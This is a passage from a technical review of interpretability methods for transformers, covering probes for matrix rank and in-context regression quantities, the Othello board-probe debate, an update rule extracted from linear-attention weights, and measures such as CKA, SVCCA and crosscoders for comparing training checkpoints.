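The network predicts the size of the largest block from the powers A to Aᵈ of a d by d matrix A. An encoder compresses each power into 32 numbers, and a two-layer transformer reads the resulting sequence. For 28 by 28 matrices with the strongest noise, the network predicted the exact size 89% of the time and was within one of it 98% of the time. It consistently beat a classical method that estimates the rank of each power from its singular values.

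Trojanowski and Wojtylak then found that, without noise, the encoder's vector for Aᵏ has a length near zero if and only if Aᵏ is zero. The transformer's attention is highest on the first power that is zero and the ones after it.

This is weak evidence about rank. Finding the largest block only requires telling rank 0 from every other rank, and the experiment does not test whether the vectors separate rank 1 from rank 5. The powers are also part of the input, and one can tell just as well from the size of a power's raw entries whether it is zero. The encoder probably helps mainly with noise, when no power is exactly zero. Shallower encoders were clearly less accurate. Length is also a nonlinear function of a vector, so a linear probe might miss what the length reveals.

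A researcher could easily test this directly by fitting a linear probe from the 32 numbers to the rank of each noise-free power. These ranks are known because the training procedure builds each matrix from known Jordan blocks. With so few inputs and thousands of matrices, the probe could memorise little.

### Does training learn the rank a task needs?

Other studies measure the rank of a matrix that the model produces. In general, this rank need not equal the rank of the input matrix X, though the two could be equal if a hidden state stored the input as the filler-role table RᵀXC.

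Exact rank is of little use for such matrices, because a trained matrix almost never has a singular value of exactly zero. Researchers therefore use effective rank, which is based on how evenly the singular values σ_k are spread:

p_k = σ_k / (σ_1 + … + σ_d), effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

A matrix with only two nonzero singular values has an exact rank of 2. Its effective rank is also 2 if the two values are equal, but 1.36 if they are 1 and 0.1. Rounding a typical rank-2 matrix from the BERT's data raises its exact rank to 7 but barely changes its effective rank.

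Larson (2026), in *When the Gradient Sees Rank*, trained a small transformer to read K pairs of key and value vectors and write a single d by d matrix Z. The predicted value for a key is Z times that key. If the keys are linearly independent and so are the values, recalling all K pairs exactly requires Z to have rank at least K. Although the loss has no term for rank, the effective rank of Z at d = 16 rose with the number of pairs, from 2.42 for one pair to 8.20 for eight and 15.09 for sixteen.

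Larson also capped the rank of Z throughout training and counted a query as recovered if the predicted and true values had a cosine similarity above 0.9. With four pairs and d = 8, the recovery rate was at most 0.0004 when the rank was capped at 3 and 0.97 when it was capped at 4.

The threshold exaggerates that jump by making it look like total failure turning into success. For K pairs of orthonormal keys and values, a matrix of rank k can reach an average cosine of at most √(k/K), which is 0.87 for rank 3 and four pairs. Training on cosine spreads the shortfall evenly, so every query can have a cosine just under 0.9. A matrix that stored three pairs perfectly and dropped the fourth would have a recovery rate of 0.75 but a lower average cosine.

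With eight pairs and a cap of 7, the ceiling is 0.935, which is above the threshold. In the one such run that converged, Larson measured an average cosine of 0.930 and a recovery rate of 0.996, even though exact recall was impossible. Larson could detect the missing rank only by applying the matrix repeatedly, following a cycle from one item to the next. Recovery fell to 0.881 after seven applications and 0.060 after 21. In four of five uncapped runs, it stayed at 0.9996 or higher throughout.

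The task may use only part of a large effective rank. In the successful uncapped runs with eight items, Z had an effective rank of 16.0, the maximum, but the part of Z that acted on the items had an effective rank of 8.0. At d = 32, with eight pairs, the learned effective rank reached 91% to 97% of its target, but recovery was only 0.41 to 0.65.

### Rank and group representations

In a second experiment, algebra determines the required rank. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that composing two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is faithful if different elements get different matrices. The group of six reorderings of three objects has a faithful representation by 2 by 2 matrices, which are the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, but none by real 1 by 1 matrices.

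Larson (2026), in *The Rank the Task Demands*, trained networks to read up to eight elements of a group and write the matrix of their product. The smallest faithful representations of the five groups have dimensions 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. When the target matrix had that rank and was padded with zeros, the average effective ranks of the unconstrained networks were 1.82, 2.82, 2.83, 3.77 and 4.67, although each network had two spare dimensions. The two groups of dimension 3 gave almost equal ranks even though only one of them is solvable, which affects how hard a group's products are to compute in parallel.

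Larson's main measurement is less informative than these figures. It restricts each matrix to a subspace of the expected dimension before computing the effective rank, so the result cannot exceed that dimension.

Capping the rank one below the dimension gave zero recovery in every run. Larson notes that this follows from the geometry, because the best possible cosine is then at most 0.894. Capping the rank exactly at the dimension is informative because success is not guaranteed. Average recovery with that cap was between 0.56 and 0.70, close to that of the uncapped networks.

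The training target was a matrix of the smallest faithful representation, so a network that learned to match it would have the same rank. The experiment shows that training can reach that rank and that this target requires no higher one. It does not test whether a network would find the smallest representation without being trained to match it.

Larson (2026), in *The Gradient Does Not See Rank*, describes a case where rank had little relation to performance. GPT-2, a small language model, solved logic puzzles while passing its intermediate reasoning through a 16 by 16 matrix. Three runs that differed only in their random seed ended with effective ranks of about 4, 12 and 13 and accuracies of 81%, 83% and 79%. Reducing the matrix to rank 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in each of four training setups.

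The cut alone can't show that rank is irrelevant, because the positions may not matter for the answer. Larson got an equally flat result by applying the same cut to part of the hidden states of an ordinary GPT-2 without the matrix, and by replacing those states with random noise. A linear probe also suggests that the positions may not matter. It predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.673 from the matrix, compared with 0.846 from the hidden state of a GPT-2 that had not been trained on the puzzles. Larson also accepts that a rank-1 matrix may be enough for this task, which would explain why training did not settle on a particular rank.

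### Hidden states and weights

Researchers also stack the hidden states of many tokens or inputs as the rows of one matrix and measure its rank. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) uses "rank collapse" to mean that this matrix approaches a rank-1 matrix as depth grows, with every token's vector nearly the same. Gopalani and Hu saw a related collapse during the loss plateau. The hidden-state matrix can have low rank whatever the rank of the input matrix.

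The data can determine the rank of a representation independently of any input matrix. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a transformer trained on sequences generated together by five independent hidden processes. Describing the five processes jointly takes 243 dimensions, but the trained embedding matrix had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, the number needed to describe the processes separately.

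*From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, a 2025 analysis of transformer training, tracks the effective rank of the weights in a one-layer transformer. The effective rank fell steadily at first, the loss then plateaued for a long time, and the rank of the key and query weights later dropped sharply.

Sharp changes of this kind also occur in networks without attention. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) measured the effective rank of each layer at 11 checkpoints over 10,000 training steps. The third layer's effective rank stayed near 8 until step 8,000 and fell to 3.4 between steps 9,000 and 10,000. These checkpoints locate the drop only to within 1,000 steps.

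## Linear and nonlinear encodings in in-context regression

Linear regression is matrix completion with one missing cell. Give each example a row, with its inputs first and its output y last:

```
 input 1   input 2 |  y
    1         0    |  3
    1         1    |  4
    2        -1    |  ?
```

If every output is the same weighted sum of the inputs, the last column is a weighted sum of the other two and does not increase the rank. The first two rows determine the weights, 3 and 1, so the missing cell is 3×2 + 1×(−1) = 5.

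In in-context linear regression, a transformer receives a prompt of (x, y) pairs followed by a new x, and predicts the corresponding y. Each prompt uses newly drawn regression weights. The network's own weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so it must solve the regression in its hidden states. The textbook method computes known intermediate quantities, which researchers can probe for.

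### The moment vector and the least-squares weights

Stack the inputs in a matrix X and the outputs in a vector y. The least-squares weights are

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

which is the ridge formula with λ = 0. A solver can compute them in two steps. It first forms the moment vector Xᵀy, the sum of the inputs with each one multiplied by its output. In the example this is 3·(1, 0) + 4·(1, 1) = (7, 4). It then multiplies by the inverse of XᵀX, which gives (3, 1). With fewer examples than inputs, many weight vectors fit, and the usual convention is to take the shortest.

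Gradient descent also uses the moment vector. If it starts from w = 0 with step size α, its first step gives w = 2αXᵀy, and its prediction for a new input x is

2α·Σ_i (x·x_i)·y_i

An attention head without the softmax can compute this sum directly, with x as the query, the old inputs as keys and the old outputs as values, so it never has to write Xᵀy into a hidden state. A network could therefore solve the task without storing either quantity where a probe could find it.

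A linear probe on the raw prompt recovers neither Xᵀy nor w, for the same reason that it cannot recover the rank of a matrix. Flipping the sign of every x and every y leaves Xᵀy and w unchanged, so the R² is 0.

### Probes on a regression transformer

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on prompts of 40 pairs with normally distributed inputs and weights. The best model had 16 layers and 512-dimensional hidden states. On problems with eight-dimensional inputs, its predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared error of at most 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more to least squares.

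They then probed a model trained on problems with four inputs. Their probe first averages the hidden states h_p over all positions p and then applies a function F:

prediction = F(Σ_p α_p·W·h_p)

The weights α_p are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns them along with W and F, and they show which positions hold the target. Akyürek and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each layer, each target and each number of examples. With few examples, the probes relied mainly on the token of the latest y.

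The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, the order in which a solver would compute them. For both targets, F worked better as a small neural network than as a linear map. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that the transformer encodes both quantities nonlinearly. By contrast, the regression transformers they built by hand, to prove that such networks can exist, store them linearly.

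The experiments included two controls. Probes on the input layer were inaccurate. Probes also did much worse on a control model whose training prompts all used the same weights, a vector of ones. This model can answer by adding up the coordinates of x, without using the examples.

The averaging step makes the input-layer control weaker than it looks. For example, a prompt with the (x, y) pairs (1, 1) and (2, 3) has the same averaged inputs and outputs, under equal weights α_p, as a prompt with the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 1), but the moment is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. So the probe cannot multiply each x by its own y at the input, however powerful F is.

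This protection disappears once attention has collected several pairs in one token, as the matrix BERT does with the cells of a row. Four pairs are only 20 numbers and fit easily into 512 coordinates, so F could do the multiplication itself. Sums of products are also easier for F to compute than a matrix inverse, so the moment vector would become readable before the weights even if the transformer had computed neither. The control model doesn't rule this out, because its task doesn't require collecting the pairs. A better control would be a model trained to recall the y of a repeated x, which must keep the pairs together but doesn't need their products.

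### Othello and the choice of labels

The regression result illustrates a general dilemma in which a powerful probe may compute the target itself, while a linear probe may miss information present in another form. The best-known case involves the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flipping the opponent's discs to their own colour.

In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether it was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that neural-network probes had an error of 26.2% on a model with random weights and 1.7% on the trained one, while linear probes did close to random. The trained model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. *Agentic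 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the concern that the probes may have worked out the board from the moves.

In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes exceeded 99% accuracy from the end of layer 4 onwards, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Changing the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the model's moves.

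The two sets of labels differ by a product. Write +1 for black and −1 for white, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = ownership × turn

If the hidden state holds ownership and turn as separate coordinates, colour is their product, as in the earlier product target, and a linear probe shared by all turns cannot recover any of it. A linear probe fitted only on black's turns would succeed, because colour and ownership then coincide.

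Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board a probe could get from simple facts about the moves. The baseline uses who first placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never simulates a flip. Garg compared it with probes on the released Othello model:

| Labels | Baseline without flips | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
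| Mine / yours / empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When the labels are black and white, the linear probe falls below the baseline, and the neural-network probe closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. When the labels are "mine" and "yours", the linear probe closes 92% of the gap. Garg fitted the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies used, so these figures are lower bounds. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" is better evidence that the model tracks flips than the neural-network probe is, because a linear probe can compute so little itself.

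The same could be true of regression. Suppose the transformer stores the least-squares weights multiplied by a scale that varies from prompt to prompt. A linear probe for the rescaled weights would succeed. A linear probe for w would do poorly, and a neural network that also reads the scale would do well. Akyürek and colleagues found this pattern but did not try other forms of the target.

Neural-network probes often perform only slightly better than linear ones. In *Refit the Probe*, the gain was at most about 0.75 percentage points at the key layers of networks trained on sequence tasks.

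A linear probe can also put most of its weight in the wrong place. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a ridge probe gives to each principal direction of the hidden states:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/m)

Here m is the number of examples. Suppose a useful direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and another direction has variance only 0.0001. If the target has variance 1 and there are 2,500 examples, chance alone gives the low-variance direction a covariance of about 0.0002 with the target. Without a penalty, its weight is about 2, compared with 0.5 for the useful direction. It adds only about 0.02 to a typical prediction, so it barely affects the score, but the probe points mostly along it. With λ = 25, its weight falls to about 0.02.

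### Evidence for and against a standard algorithm

Later studies examined which method these transformers use to solve regressions. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), the researchers refitted the model's output layer at each transformer layer, in effect probing for the answer. The predictions improved with depth at a rate similar to that of Newton's method, with each middle layer matching about three iterations.

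Newton's method finds the inverse of a matrix by repeated multiplication. For a single number a, it updates a guess M to 2M − aM². Starting from a guess of 0.1 for the inverse of 4, it gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The relative error squares at each step, from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. Gradient descent shrinks its error only by a constant factor at each step, so the two methods would produce different error curves across a transformer's layers. A matching curve is indirect evidence that the transformer uses that method, since other procedures could improve at a similar rate.

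Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested the idea outside the training data. They used 20-dimensional inputs but confined the training inputs to a 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer did well on new prompts from that subspace and badly on prompts from the other ten dimensions, whereas least squares works equally well on both. The transformer also failed to match least squares restricted to the training subspace.

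The network could still have an algorithm despite this failure, because training gave it no reason to read the other ten dimensions correctly, and any method fails if it misreads its inputs. Hill and colleagues also found that, once there were enough examples, the transformer's error on familiar prompts was several orders of magnitude above that of least squares. This is compatible with the agreement to within 0.01 in 2022. Without noise, least squares is exact up to rounding as soon as the examples determine the weights, so even a good approximation has a far larger error by comparison.

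*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a 12-layer transformer, which lost accuracy when the distribution of the outputs changed. The same change would not have affected gradient descent in this way. Together, these studies suggest that the networks learn an approximation to least squares that depends on their training data.

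A change of data can also lower a probe's score without changing how well the network encodes the target. Garg trained transformers on a simpler problem related to regression, in which each prompt lists the results of several studies of one effect. The best estimate weights each study by 1/(σ_i² + τ²), where σ_i² is the study's known sampling variance and τ² is a hidden variance between studies. The sum of these weights corresponds to XᵀX. Probes for the logarithm of this sum reached an R² of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 when sampling noise dominated.

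The best possible score for predictions from the full prompt had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the best score from the sampling variances alone had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The probes recovered 78% of the range between these two limits before the change and 82% after it, so the data had become less informative but the network's encoding had not worsened.

The upper limit also depends on which weights the probe has to predict. The least-squares weights are a function of the prompt, so a perfect score is possible, but the true weights that generated the prompt are not a function of it. With two noise-free examples and four input dimensions, the examples fix only half of the variation in the true weights, so no probe can exceed an R² of 0.5. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this limit by probing for the least-squares weights.

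In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse regressions in which each prompt's weight vector is w = Uβ, where U has few columns and is the same for all prompts. The weight vectors of many prompts then form a low-rank matrix. Tang and colleagues prove that the data determine U only up to a rotation of its columns, so a probe for β would face the same ambiguity as a probe for the factors of a matrix.

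They also looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using prompts that illustrate factual relations. A subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, carried most of the information the model needed to recover from corrupted examples. These prompts contain no regressions, so the result supports only the prediction that task information is low-dimensional.

### An update rule taken from the weights

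In a small enough network, researchers can skip the probe and read the computation from the weights. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* does this for transformers that fill in the missing corner D of a low-rank matrix:

```
 A  C
 B  D
```

In regression terms, the rows of A are the example inputs and the rows of C are their outputs. The rows of B are new inputs, and the rows of D are the outputs to predict. The main experiments used 20 by 20 matrices of rank 10 with a 2 by 2 corner missing. Each row is a token, and the network has linear attention (attention without the softmax) and no feedforward layers.

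The researchers pruned the network from eight heads per layer to one, which barely changed its error. They then grouped similar weight values, dropped small ones, and checked that the accuracy held up. The remaining weight matrices were almost diagonal, with three distinct numbers per layer. Multiplying them out turns each layer into a rule of two lines, one for the complete columns and one for the columns with the gap:

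```
 A ← A − ηρ·A·AᵀA      B ← B − ηρ·B·AᵀA
 C ← C − γρ·A·AᵀC      D ← D − γρ·B·AᵀC
```

Here ρ is 1 divided by the square of A's largest singular value, and D starts at zero. In the trained network, η was about 1 and γ about 1.9.

The rule works because every row of B is a weighted sum of the rows of A, and the same weighted sum of the rows of C gives the missing corner. Each step changes D and this sum of C's rows by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Once C has shrunk to zero, D equals minus the missing corner, and flipping its sign gives the answer.

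Updating A makes C shrink faster. Suppose A has singular values 3 and 1, with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the values in the researchers' convergence proof. The part of C that belongs to the larger singular value vanishes in one step. If A stayed fixed, the other part would shrink by a ninth per step, leaving 55% after five steps. Updating A lowers the ratio between its singular values from 3 to 2.08, 1.50, 1.17 and 1.03 over the first four steps. The remaining share of the other part then falls to 89%, 68%, 38%, 10% and 0.6% over five steps. The acceleration resembles that of Newton's method.

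To check the rule, the researchers compared its intermediate results with the transformer's activations at each layer. Across four layers and ten training runs, the mean squared difference per entry stayed below 6 × 10⁻⁴. The data formula gives the input entries a variance of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so the difference is well under 1% of the input variance, though it is larger relative to later activations, which are smaller. The same rule fitted networks with narrow attention and networks whose heads each had access to only part of the data. The rule also runs without the network, and the researchers used it to complete much larger matrices than the network was trained on.

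Linear probes would not have detected this algorithm. Each update multiplies three of the blocks together, so flipping the sign of the whole prompt flips every hidden state at every layer but leaves the moment matrix AᵀC and the regression weights unchanged. By the argument used for the raw prompt, a linear probe for either one, fitted across prompts, has an R² of 0 at every layer, even though the network solves the regression. The network's attention scores are, up to scale, the entries of BAᵀ, and they multiply C directly, so AᵀC never appears as a vector in a hidden state.

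In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues found the same update rule for a single missing cell and interpreted it as an improved form of gradient descent. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* disputes this interpretation because gradient descent adjusts a set of regression weights, whereas the network only transforms data and is never given any indication that such weights exist. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, but they differ over whether the network computes regression weights as an intermediate step, and the update rule contains no variable for them.

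The method depends on an unusually simple network. The matrix BERT has softmax attention, feedforward layers and learned embeddings, so its weights do not reduce to a few matrix products. Even for small linear-attention networks, explanations can be incomplete. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that approximates the least-squares formula, which is awkward for attention because it requires division. A network trained with a penalty on weight size mainly used this construction, but part of its mechanism remained unexplained. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), adds a mask to the attention and gives a new construction that the trained network uses.

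## Comparing representations between training checkpoints

Most of the probes described so far were applied to finished networks. To find out when a structure appears, researchers compare checkpoints from the same training run. The hidden states at two checkpoints have the same number of coordinates, but training does not keep each coordinate's meaning fixed. The same information can therefore lie along different directions at step 10,000 and step 20,000, and comparison methods differ in how they treat this change.

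### Refitted and frozen probes

A refitted probe gets new weights at each checkpoint, while a frozen probe keeps the weights it learned at one checkpoint when applied to the others. Both scores depend on whether a linear map can recover the quantity at that checkpoint, but the frozen probe's score also depends on whether the quantity still lies along the same directions.

The four hidden states from the introduction show the difference. Their probe was W = (2, −1). Suppose that further training rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a):

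```
 before      after      target    frozen (2, −1)    refitted (1, 2)
 ( 1,  1)   (−1,  1)      1            −3                  1
 ( 1, −1)   ( 1,  1)      3             1                  3
 (−1,  1)   (−1, −1)     −3            −1                 −3
 (−1, −1)   ( 1, −1)     −1             3                 −1
```

The frozen probe's R² falls from 1 to −1, but the refitted probe's R² is still 1 because the hidden states contain the same information as before. If only the frozen probe fails, the hidden states still encode the information linearly, but in a different way.

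*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes both kinds of comparison on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from early in training. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its last hidden state by a row of weights for that word. These rows form the readout, and a readout taken from another checkpoint works like a frozen probe. At step 1,000, a Pythia model with a billion parameters scores "is" above "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final readout to the same hidden state gives "are" the higher score.

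In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, probes refitted at each of 32 checkpoints told singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512. The model's choice of verb was still at chance then, and no readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better. The controls matter because there were only 320 prompts, fewer than the number of coordinates. He and colleagues kept prompts with the same noun together when they split the data, and probes on the prompt's tokens alone or on random vectors stayed near chance.

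The frozen readouts were harder to interpret. On hidden states from step 1,000 of the smaller model, the final readout raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. When He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566. Aligning two checkpoints before comparing them can therefore reverse the conclusion. Their results on ordinary text were less sensitive to alignment. The step-1,000 readout predicted the next word from step-256 hidden states better than the step-256 readout did, and intermediate readouts kept an advantage after alignment.

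A similar method needs no labels. The researcher finds the principal components of the final model's vectors and plots the vectors of earlier checkpoints along the same directions. A pattern that shows up in an early checkpoint's plot already lies along directions that the final model uses. The plot leaves out everything along other directions, which can include structure that the model had early and lost later.

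Researchers can also copy some weights from one checkpoint into another and see whether the output improves. The copied weights read the receiving checkpoint's hidden states much as a frozen probe does. If the output doesn't improve, the rest of the model may lack the information, or it may store it where the copied weights don't read it.

### CKA and canonical correlation

Probes compare checkpoints one target at a time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for neural networks, gives a single score for two whole sets of hidden states. X and Y hold the vectors of the same m examples at two checkpoints, one row per example, after subtracting the average of each column. The linear version is

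CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of X and every coordinate of Y. It also equals the sum of products between the entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two tables of dot products between examples. CKA is therefore high when the same examples lie close together in both sets.

Applying the same rotation to every hidden state leaves all dot products unchanged, so the CKA between the original and rotated states is 1. In the four-point example, XᵀX and YᵀY are both 4I, and YᵀX has two entries of size 4 and two of 0, so CKA is 32/32 = 1.

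CKA gives much more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose an early checkpoint has a single feature of variance 100 and a later one has gained an unrelated feature of variance 1:

```
 early       late
 ( 10, 0)    ( 10,  1)
 ( 10, 0)    ( 10, −1)
 (−10, 0)    (−10,  1)
 (−10, 0)    (−10, −1)
```

The CKA score is 100² / (100 · √(100² + 1²)), or about 0.99995. The R² of a refitted probe for the new feature rises from 0 to 1. The new feature could be as important as a cell's column, and a plot of CKA over training would show no visible change.

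Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats all directions equally. It finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Its score is the average of these correlations. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) adds a first step that keeps only the highest-variance directions, just enough to explain 99% of the variance. In the example, the new feature accounts for 1/101 of the variance, slightly under 1%, so SVCCA drops it and gives a score of 1.

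Plain CCA would also give 1 here, because it averages over the directions of the smaller set. It is better at detecting when one feature replaces another. If a feature of variance 100 stays the same between checkpoints and a feature of variance 1 is completely replaced, CCA gives 0.5, CKA 0.9999 and SVCCA 1.

| Method | Every hidden state rotates by 90 degrees | A feature of variance 1 appears beside one of variance 100 | What it leaves out |
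|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | Score stays at 1 | R² for the new feature rises from 0 to 1 | Where the information lies |
| Frozen probe, fitted early | R² falls from 1 to −1 | No change | Information along new directions |
| Projection onto the final top component | The pattern changes or disappears | No change | All other directions |
| CKA | 1 | 0.99995 | Most of what happens in low-variance directions |
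| SVCCA | 1 | 1 | Scale, and the last 1% of the variance |
| Weight transplant | Fails unless the other weights rotate too | Depends on what the copied weights read | Information that the copied weights can't read |

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare every layer during training with every layer of the finished network. In two image classifiers, the lower layers, those near the input, reached their final form first, apart from the very top layers. They then froze the lower layers one after another during training, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

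CCA can't distinguish between representations when the data set is too small. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity score unchanged by invertible linear maps is the same for all full-rank representations once there are at least as many coordinates as examples. This is also when a linear probe can fit any labels, as discussed earlier. The matrix BERT has only 49 positional embeddings, so with 64 or more coordinates, CCA would give a perfect score between any two checkpoints, or between a trained model and an unrelated random one. SVCCA, which first keeps only the directions that explain 99% of the variance, would hardly help, because random vectors spread their variance so evenly that it would keep nearly all of them.

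### Tests of CKA's reliability

CKA avoids that particular flaw, but it also gives high scores to unrelated data when there are many more coordinates than examples. A direct calculation for two independent sets of random vectors with m examples and d coordinates gives an expected score of roughly

d / (m + d)

With 200 examples and 4,096 coordinates, this value is 0.95. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows the effect with random vectors and notes that REEF, a method for checking whether one language model derives from another, uses 200 examples.

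The inflation comes from each example's dot product with itself, which is large in both sets whether or not they are related. Debiased CKA removes this contribution. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the ordinary CKA score for random matrices rose with the number of columns, while the debiased score correctly showed no similarity. The correction can still fail when few inputs and few neurons are sampled. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) proves that a common estimator can then be arbitrarily small even for perfectly aligned data. This matters less for a transformer, whose coordinates are all available, than for brain recordings.

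Debiasing also doesn't stop a few examples from dominating the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of vectors with a copy in which one vector has moved very far away. Their theorem implies that CKA then approaches

(1 / (m − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average squared length) · √D

where x is the vector before the move and D is the number of directions over which the variance effectively spreads. For 10,000 examples, a vector of typical length and D = 100, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 vectors are identical. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), perturbing 2% of the points more and more strongly drove CKA to nearly zero.

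Davari and colleagues also shifted the representations of all images in one class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA dropped to nearly 0, but one linear classifier was still right more than 90% of the time on both versions. They then retrained an image classifier to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. They could make nearly all the scores high or low, or arrange them in the shape of a Christmas tree, and accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%. In the network retrained for high scores, the representations of a group of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest. Ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular CKA score, so these experiments don't show how often it causes such changes.

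High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of three image networks, one trained normally, one trained on random labels and one with random weights, though their features looked very different. Comparisons of checkpoints therefore need the CKA score against the untrained network as a baseline.

Two experiments show that CKA depends mainly on the principal components with the largest variance. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that, for vectors whose variance falls steeply from one component to the next, removing only the first component lowered CKA to 0.273 and debiased CKA to 0.262. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed components of a BERT layer, starting with the smallest, until the difference from the original exceeded the difference between two BERTs trained from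 different random seeds. As measured by CKA, the difference exceeded this threshold only after they had removed 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

A weighted form of CCA passed the threshold at about 55%, when the probe was still at 75%. But it failed on random seeds, making layer 7 of one BERT appear further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues got the most consistent results from the older orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of representations onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It passed the threshold at about 85%, with the probe at 70%.

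Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear probes on two sets of vectors agree, averaged over many possible targets. A single target, such as a cell's column, can have little influence on that average. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that the designers of such measures never meant them to show that two systems work the same way inside, so a high CKA between checkpoints does not show that they compute their answers in the same way.

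### Sparse dictionaries shared between checkpoints

More recent methods are designed to follow individual features through training. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. If a researcher trains a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, the features in one dictionary are not matched to those in another. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints.

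Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. For each token, x_c is the hidden state at checkpoint c, and a single list of feature strengths f has to reconstruct all of them:

```
f    = max(0, Σ_c E_c·x_c + b)
x̂_c  = D_c·f + b_c
loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i·‖D_c,i‖
```

E_c and D_c are the encoder and decoder weights for checkpoint c, and D_c,i is the direction of feature i there. The second part of the loss penalises the use of many features. Since each checkpoint has its own directions, a feature can rotate during training and remain the same entry in the dictionary. To see when a feature exists, one compares the lengths of its directions:

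relative norm = ‖D_2,i‖ / (‖D_1,i‖ + ‖D_2,i‖)

The second checkpoint's share of a feature's decoder norm is 0.5 if the feature only rotates and 1 if it exists only at the second checkpoint. A crosscoder can still miss the low-variance feature from the CKA example, because including it hardly lowers the reconstruction error.

Bayazit and colleagues also studied when in training a feature matters for choosing the correct verb form. They estimated how much setting the feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then computed each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Early on, many of the important features responded to particular word pieces, such as "-ans". Later ones responded to broader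 groups, such as plural nouns for people, and a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the final checkpoint. New features continued to appear after accuracy had levelled off.

These effects are approximated from gradients, and people wrote the feature descriptions after reading examples. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose. A study by He and colleagues measured that dependence after fitting a single dictionary to the readout weights of 32 Pythia checkpoints. In their main dictionary for the billion-parameter model, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did when they refitted it without the checkpoints before step 256.

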